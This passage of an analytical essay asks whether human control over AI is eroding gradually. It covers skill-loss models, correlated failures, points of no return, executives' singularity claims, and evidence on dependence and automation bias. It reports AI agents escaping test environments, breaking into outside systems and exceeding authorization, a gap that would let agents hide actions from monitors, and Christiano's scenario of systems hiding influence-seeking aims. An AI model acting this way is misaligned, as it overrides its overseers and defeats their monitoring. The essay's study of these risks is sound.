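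Huang and Vishnoi say that the model describes the general pattern and isn't calibrated to real people. It also assumes that someone who works without AI eventually becomes perfect, so it predicts that AI help always makes performance worse in the long run, even when it helps at first. That prediction would fail if people's unaided skill levelled off below the AI's. A rule that fixed the share of delegated work would remove the tipping point, but it would preserve little skill if the share were high. With 80 percent of tasks delegated, a person's skill would settle at 0.11.

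In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulate 100 people who delegate more to AI when it is more capable than they are and when others delegate. Average human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on their scale, but it drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. The drop is steepest when AI capability is near 0.85, though this threshold moves between 0.82 and 0.92 as the settings change. The main simulations assume that AI can do 70 percent of tasks and that its capability stays fixed.

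Park and colleagues based their rates of forgetting on studies of exam results, endoscopy, navigation and flying. They stress that this evidence supports the rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. In their equations, the state in which people keep their skills is stable until AI capability reaches 1. The threshold near 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where chance events push some people over the dividing line earlier. They estimate that GPT-4 was already at about 0.86 in 2023, though the test scores they used may overstate its capability. If both the estimate and the threshold are right, large losses of skill should follow.

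In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a person's reasoning and knowledge support each other, and AI can weaken this support. As the AI's capacity grows, the stable state moves closer to a tipping point. They meet at a capacity of about 12 on the model's scale, above which the stable state no longer exists. This happens only if AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge beyond a threshold, which depends on the model's other assumptions.

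All three models assume a feedback loop in which people lose skill and AI use makes the loss worse, so they aren't evidence that such a loop operates in real life. They also describe a loss of skill rather than a loss of control. An abrupt loss of skill would create dependence, but somebody with an objective would still have to exploit that dependence to take control.

The models can help identify what to measure. Park and colleagues cite research by Marten Scheffer and others which found that systems near a critical transition often take longer to recover from small disturbances and vary more from one moment to the next. If a hospital went a day without its scan-reading software, the resulting queue might take two days to clear in the first year and six in the fourth. That slower recovery would be a warning even if the hospital's everyday results were excellent. An abrupt change caused by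 one large shock, however, may come without any such warning.

### Many failures on the same day

A hospital whose software fails can send its patients elsewhere, if the software there still works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 hospitals, that each hospital's software is down on 1 percent of days, and that the country can cope if fewer than ten are down on the same day. If the failures are independent, ten or more hospitals will be down on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the country will be unable to cope three or four days a year.

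Each hospital has the same record in both cases, so an inspector who checked the hospitals one by one would see no difference. The danger could build over twenty years as hospitals switched to the most popular supplier, even if no hospital's own service became less reliable.

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives a reason why even different systems might fail together. Developers train AI by searching through huge numbers of possible systems for those that perform well. Some of these might seek influence for themselves, and they would pass the tests because doing so is a good way to gain it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. While people can still shut such systems down, they have reason to be useful and appear harmless.

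At some point, people would depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Systems that seek influence would then have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expects the loss of control to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in situations unlike those they were trained for, causing them to fail too. Frightened people would make things worse. The main difference from an ordinary disaster is that humans would have to rebuild while capable machines competed with them for control.

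A takeover of this kind might not involve any visible destruction. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find it ignored. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems. In the comments, Carl Shulman worried that readers would picture a future without robot armies. He argued that by that stage any army worth having would be made of machines, so people couldn't win back control by force. The machines would have a decisive strategic advantage even though none of them had advanced much faster than the rest.

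Influence-seeking is the least certain step because it requires systems that hide their aims for years and can judge when people have become unable to recover. People would shut down a system that acted too early, and they would then be on their guard. The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a warning of this kind. Christiano worries that good engineers will fix small failures so promptly that no medium-sized failure ever frightens people into reducing their dependence. An ordinary shared fault, like the one in the hospitals, requires none of these assumptions. It could still do enormous damage, but people would have a better chance of repairing it.

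### The last chance to act

If control can fail abruptly after a long build-up, it may be too late to act by the day it fails. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before machines have any political power.

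One of his examples is a laboratory that has safely contained a superhuman AI but doesn't know how to make it do what people want. Other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. Machines don't rule anyone in these examples, and the second and third don't require a very capable AI.

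The last chance to prevent a loss can come years before the loss itself. Suppose only one person in a country can still teach doctors to read scans, training takes five years, and she will retire in year twelve. The last full course must therefore start by year seven. Hospitals work as well that year as they did the year before.

Kokotajlo's definition is looser than it first appears. He also describes the point of no return as the date when people have "significantly less influence" over the future than they used to, but people with less influence may still have enough to recover. He accepts that influence might fade over several years and may already have begun to. If it fades gradually, the "date" only approximates a longer process.

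The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in 2026 Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, but everything seems the same to them as before. The comparison explains how people could pass a point of no return without noticing. It is less helpful for judging whether such a point exists, because the laws of physics set a black hole's horizon at a definite distance, while no known law sets a similar boundary for a society.

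Gary Marcus disagrees that people have lost control. He wrote that we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason we don't. He is probably right that we can, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping a system can still be very hard for an organization that has no replacement for it. The paper adds that backup systems, rehearsed plans for switching over, and people who keep their skills all make stopping easier. Our willingness to shut AI off may therefore change over time, even if we remain able to do it.

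### Does there have to be a point of no return?

Accounts of gradual change often assume a point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues describe the disempowerment they fear as permanent, so at some stage it would have to become impossible to reverse. They haven't said what stage that is. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues list finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened as a task for future research.

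Recovering control might just become more expensive each year. Suppose that returning a country's power grid to human control would cost 1 percent of a year's national income in the first year after automation, 2 percent in the second, and so on. If voters would pay at most 5 percent, the opportunity seems to end after year five. But after a week of blackouts they might pay 15 percent, and could then still recover control in year fifteen. The apparent point of no return depends on how much voters will pay, which can change quickly.

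A definition can also put a sharp boundary in a smooth change. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) defines the effective centre of control as whichever person, institution or machine has the greatest capacity to change the state of the world, provided it has authority over something important. If a machine's capacity grew from 49 to 51 while a government's stayed at 50, the centre would move to the machine. As with the heap of sand, the exact boundary would matter little, because hardly anything else would have changed and the government could still overtake the machine the following year.

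Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade could need centuries of practice to recover it. Their learning equation has no true point of no return, because a small term for education lets people relearn from nothing. With no delegation, the time needed to get from zero to the average 2003 score in an international maths test for 15-year-olds is about 5.1 divided by the learning rate. They estimate that rate at 0.013 from national test scores, so if it is a yearly rate, recovery would take about 400 years. But the 15-year-olds who sat the test had also started from zero, and they needed only fifteen years. A society that still had teachers and textbooks could presumably do the same.

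Losing a skill therefore seems unlikely to be a point of no return, at least while somebody can still teach it. Human extinction would certainly be one. Another would be the arrival of an opponent, whether a machine or a group of people, that could stop anyone from recovering control and that nobody could remove. Voters willing to pay 15 percent of national income to take back the power grid can do so only if its operator lets them or they can force it to. A gradual loss of control could make such an opponent more likely, since people would have fewer ways to resist one.

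## Is the shift already under way?

Several heads of AI companies announced in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. They used the word in different senses, and few of them were talking about whether people were losing control.

### What the executives meant

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". He described the singularity as happening "bit by bit" along one smooth curve, which is closest to Kurzweil's sense of the term. The phrase "event horizon" suggests Vinge's sense, in which nobody can foresee what comes next, but Altman can't have meant it strictly, because he forecast AI with new insights for 2026 and perhaps robots doing physical tasks for 2027. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without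 people. He also wanted society to set limits on how people use AI, which assumes that people are still in charge.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* traces further announcements in 2026. In March, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia claimed that human-level AI had effectively arrived, which is a claim about capability. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still to come.

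Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In a podcast released three days later, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. That would be Good's sense of the word, but the remark is ambiguous. Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had made the same announcement in January. If the singularity was here in both January and July, it makes most sense as a long period that people are living through.

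The critics mostly had Good's sense in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached. A month earlier, Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could take on a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Altman could agree with everything Yampolskiy believes about the machines and still call rapid progress the singularity, so they disagree at least partly about what the word means.

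Marcus went through the definitions one at a time and found no machine that far surpasses every person, no merging of people with computers, no loss of the ability to look ahead, and no technology growing beyond human control. Shivam reports that only one of the experts who commented to the news site Business Insider, the author James Barrat, sided with Altman. Barrat cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which he took as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". His claim is at least about control, and evidence can support or undermine it.

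### The announcements of November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Two days later, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He was replying to a post about the proof, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name a model or give specific evidence.

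Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere. His examples are evidence that machines are not yet better than people at everything, but they are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which only requires machines to be good at AI research.

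Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, wrote that models will clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that humanity could hardly keep control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He was warning about the future. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and insisted that this path "is not inevitable".

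Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a shorter timeline. He wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future "within three to 12 months", so he presumably thinks people still control it now. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) links the group's new forecast to a METR report from early November, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before.

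Altman sounded much more optimistic on 1 December. He spoke of a "new renaissance" at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business and predicted that what people expect of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

These speakers may all be sincere, but most have money or reputations that depend on how important AI seems, so their announcements are weak evidence. To find out whether control is already moving, it helps to test three narrower claims: that people are becoming more dependent on machines, that machines' judgement settles more decisions, and that people are finding it harder to take those decisions back.

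### Growing use is not a transfer of control

People who think the shift is well advanced often point to how many people and firms use AI. The United States Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI recently. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. In September 2023 the share was 3.7 percent, but the question then covered only AI used in producing goods or services, so part of the difference comes from the broader wording. Even on the broader question, nearly four in five firms had not used AI recently.

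A higher adoption rate still wouldn't show that control had moved. Suppose all 1,000 firms in a town use AI to draft advertisements, which the owners read before printing. Now suppose instead that only one firm uses AI, but it is the town's only bank and lets the AI decide who gets a mortgage. A survey would record 100 percent adoption in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second, even though machines decide far more that matters to people in the second.

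Use can even grow because people have kept control. A restaurant owner may be willing to try software that plans her staff's shifts if she can cancel it at the end of the month, but she would probably hesitate if cancelling took two years and a lawyer. A rise in use might therefore reflect how little people think they are risking.

Growth in use creates opportunities for control to move, because people can't come to depend on a machine they never use or defer to one that gives no judgements. The Census figures show that the conditions for a shift are spreading among American firms. To find out whether control is actually shifting, researchers have to look at what people do when the machine is unavailable or wrong.

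### What happens when the machine is missing

The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it.

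Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study is close to a test of dependence, because it measured how well people did when they had to work without AI. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. Taking the AI away would therefore have lowered the detection rate by about 3 percentage points, leaving it 6 points below where it was before the AI was introduced. Nobody had intended that 6-point drop, and a hospital that looked only at its AI-assisted results couldn't have seen it.

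The fall may have other causes. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Oddly, the rate with AI was lower than the doctors' own rate had been three months earlier. A change in the patients or more rushed work would explain that, and either could explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or never see it. The study also ended too soon to show whether the doctors' skill would have kept falling, levelled off or come back with practice.

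Later work has looked more at people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI users had finished the task only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been due to chance.

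Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, had a similar result. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one. The harm was largely absent among students whose chatbot gave hints but not answers.

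Unlike the Polish study, these experiments used random assignment, but the developers and students in them failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Over time, that could be the more serious problem. A hospital can have an experienced doctor practise without AI to recover a skill, but it can't restore one that its young doctors never learned. The experiments were short, however, and a quiz on the same day would miss any skills that people may pick up later because they need them at work.

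Marcus describes firms that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again, which gives some reason to doubt that dependence is growing. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some executives blamed AI's costs and limitations. If firms can reverse the change within a year or two, they weren't very dependent. But they could hire because trained people were still looking for work. Rehiring would be harder in an occupation where a whole generation had learned with AI from the first day.

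On this evidence, dependence on AI has probably grown quickly in some skilled jobs, but nobody has measured it across an economy. Asking firms how long they could run without AI, and what it would cost them, would be more useful than another survey of how many use it.

### What happens when the machine is wrong

Real authority passes to a machine when its judgement settles a question that a person still formally decides. One sign might be how often people overrule the machine, but the rates vary widely. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of the drug safety alerts they got from prescribing software. At Polish job centres, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

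The doctors clearly hadn't ceded control to their software, which many of them found a nuisance. The clerks seem to have done so, but a low rate could also mean that they checked the advice and agreed with it, as with the hospital consultant. One way to find out is to give people advice known to be wrong and see whether they follow it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

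| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did equally well when the suggestion was right, so their ordinary results would have hidden the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. In those cases the radiologists formally made the decision, but they often followed the supposed AI.

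Readers might have been more careful in a real clinic, because no patient's health depended on their answers in the study. They might also have followed a senior colleague's wrong suggestion just as often, so the study may only show that people rely on a program as they have always relied on other advisers. But one program giving the same wrong suggestion in every room is a larger problem for a hospital than one overconfident consultant.

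Conversations with chatbots offer a wider view. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations, so that the researchers didn't have to read them. It looked for three ways in which Claude might weaken a person's own judgement:

- Claude might confirm a false belief, for example that strangers are plotting against the user. The severe form appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.
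- It might make a moral judgement on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner toxic. The severe form appeared in about one in 2,100.
- It might write or plan something important that the user then does as instructed, such as sending a message to a partner word for word. The severe form appeared in about one in 6,000.

Milder forms were much more common, appearing in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Problems appeared most often when people discussed relationships, lifestyle and other personal matters.

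Severe cases are rare, but the number of conversations is very large. At a hypothetical service with 60 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 6,000 would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the more serious patterns became more frequent. They couldn't tell why. Claude might have changed, or people might have become more willing to discuss private matters with it. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical.

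The main limit is that Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A person may ask Claude whether to leave her husband, get a firm answer, and then ignore it. Most conversations don't show what the person did next, but in a small number the researchers found signs that someone had acted on Claude's response. Some people, for example, had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it because it didn't sound like them.

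An opponent would add that far fewer than one conversation in a hundred was severe, and that many of these users had asked for what they got. The second point is less reassuring, because users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. A company that trains its models to please people could therefore increase the problem without meaning to. Two of the four researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. A replication by people with no stake in the theory would be valuable, although the overlap doesn't make the figures wrong.

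Alpöge's proof first appeared in November as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it. The organizations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the day after its release, and others later rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, which one person could read in five or six weeks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as open.

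Mathematicians therefore accepted a proof that no person had read, but people still controlled how it was checked. They had written and tested the checking program, and they confirmed that the statement it checked was the Riemann hypothesis. For another proof that Anthropic released that week, about the difficulty of certain algebraic problems, whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers", according to the accompanying paper. If that became normal, a person might still sign the paper, but machines would decide both what had been proved and whether it was what people had asked for.

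VentureBeat points out that human researchers still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results. So far, then, mathematicians have handed some of the checking to machines but still choose the questions. The same is true of AI research, where people still choose the goals even as machines do more of the work.

### Can people still take decisions back?

Control becomes hard to recover when people notice that something has gone wrong but can't stop it. The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of this. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 separate actions over several days, according to a forensic report cited by Shivam. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got out of a test environment and entered the systems of several outside organizations, according to Live Science.

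More cases emerged in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies found no sign that anything secret had leaked. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

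Sceptics blame people for the July break-in. Marcus stresses that someone at OpenAI had launched the test without the company's usual safeguards. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the agents escaped because of incompetent network security. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that the agents never abandoned the goal people had given them, which was to get a high score. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said a real singularity would require AI that can set its own goals and sustain itself, and he saw neither ability.

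These points are good reasons to reject the idea that the agents had woken up and rebelled. But even if bad engineering was the cause, they don't show that people were in control, because nobody at OpenAI had decided that its agents should attack another company. An agent can take a decision away from people while still pursuing the goal they gave it.

People then regained control. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) covers the first pause, which OpenAI announced in August. The company paused again on 25 September, within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites, and resumed on 1 October after blocking its models' access to the internet. It also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping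 Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI's unilateral stop is evidence against the claim that nobody can stop. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies had signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI did so two months later, while competing fiercely with Anthropic.

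But OpenAI gave up little by pausing. The second pause lasted six days, and a successor to the withheld model came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the company announced it was withholding the first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the successor "High" for its ability to improve AI and "Critical" for cybersecurity. The company had changed its safeguards and timetable but was still building more capable machines. A week's pause can't show whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay while its rivals carried on.

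The pauses also tested only the maker's ability to stop training. Hospitals, banks and ministries still had the finished models they use. The incidents therefore don't show how long customers would need to give up a model, which could be years even if the company might be able to stop training its next one in an afternoon.

People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes. It is encouraging that outsiders found and reported the monitoring gap, but the gap also means that a count of known incidents may be too low.

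Governments did much less than the company. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". At the end of that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to police themselves. California and New York have laws that make the largest developers report serious safety incidents, but legislators passed both in 2025, before any of this happened, and New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to the end of 2027 and later.

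People who think control is slipping read this as a sign that governments already need AI companies too much to restrain them. Trump said he thought the fears were overblown and wanted to stay ahead of China. A government that could act but prefers not to still has control, even if it uses that control badly. Until it tries to stop something, though, it looks the same from outside as a government that can't.

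Poland reversed such a shift on a small scale. Its constitutional court ruled against the program at the job centres in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. The clerks had hardly ever overruled the machine, so in practice it had made most of the decisions, but the state could still take back control. The state had run the program for only about five years, and the job centres still had their clerks.
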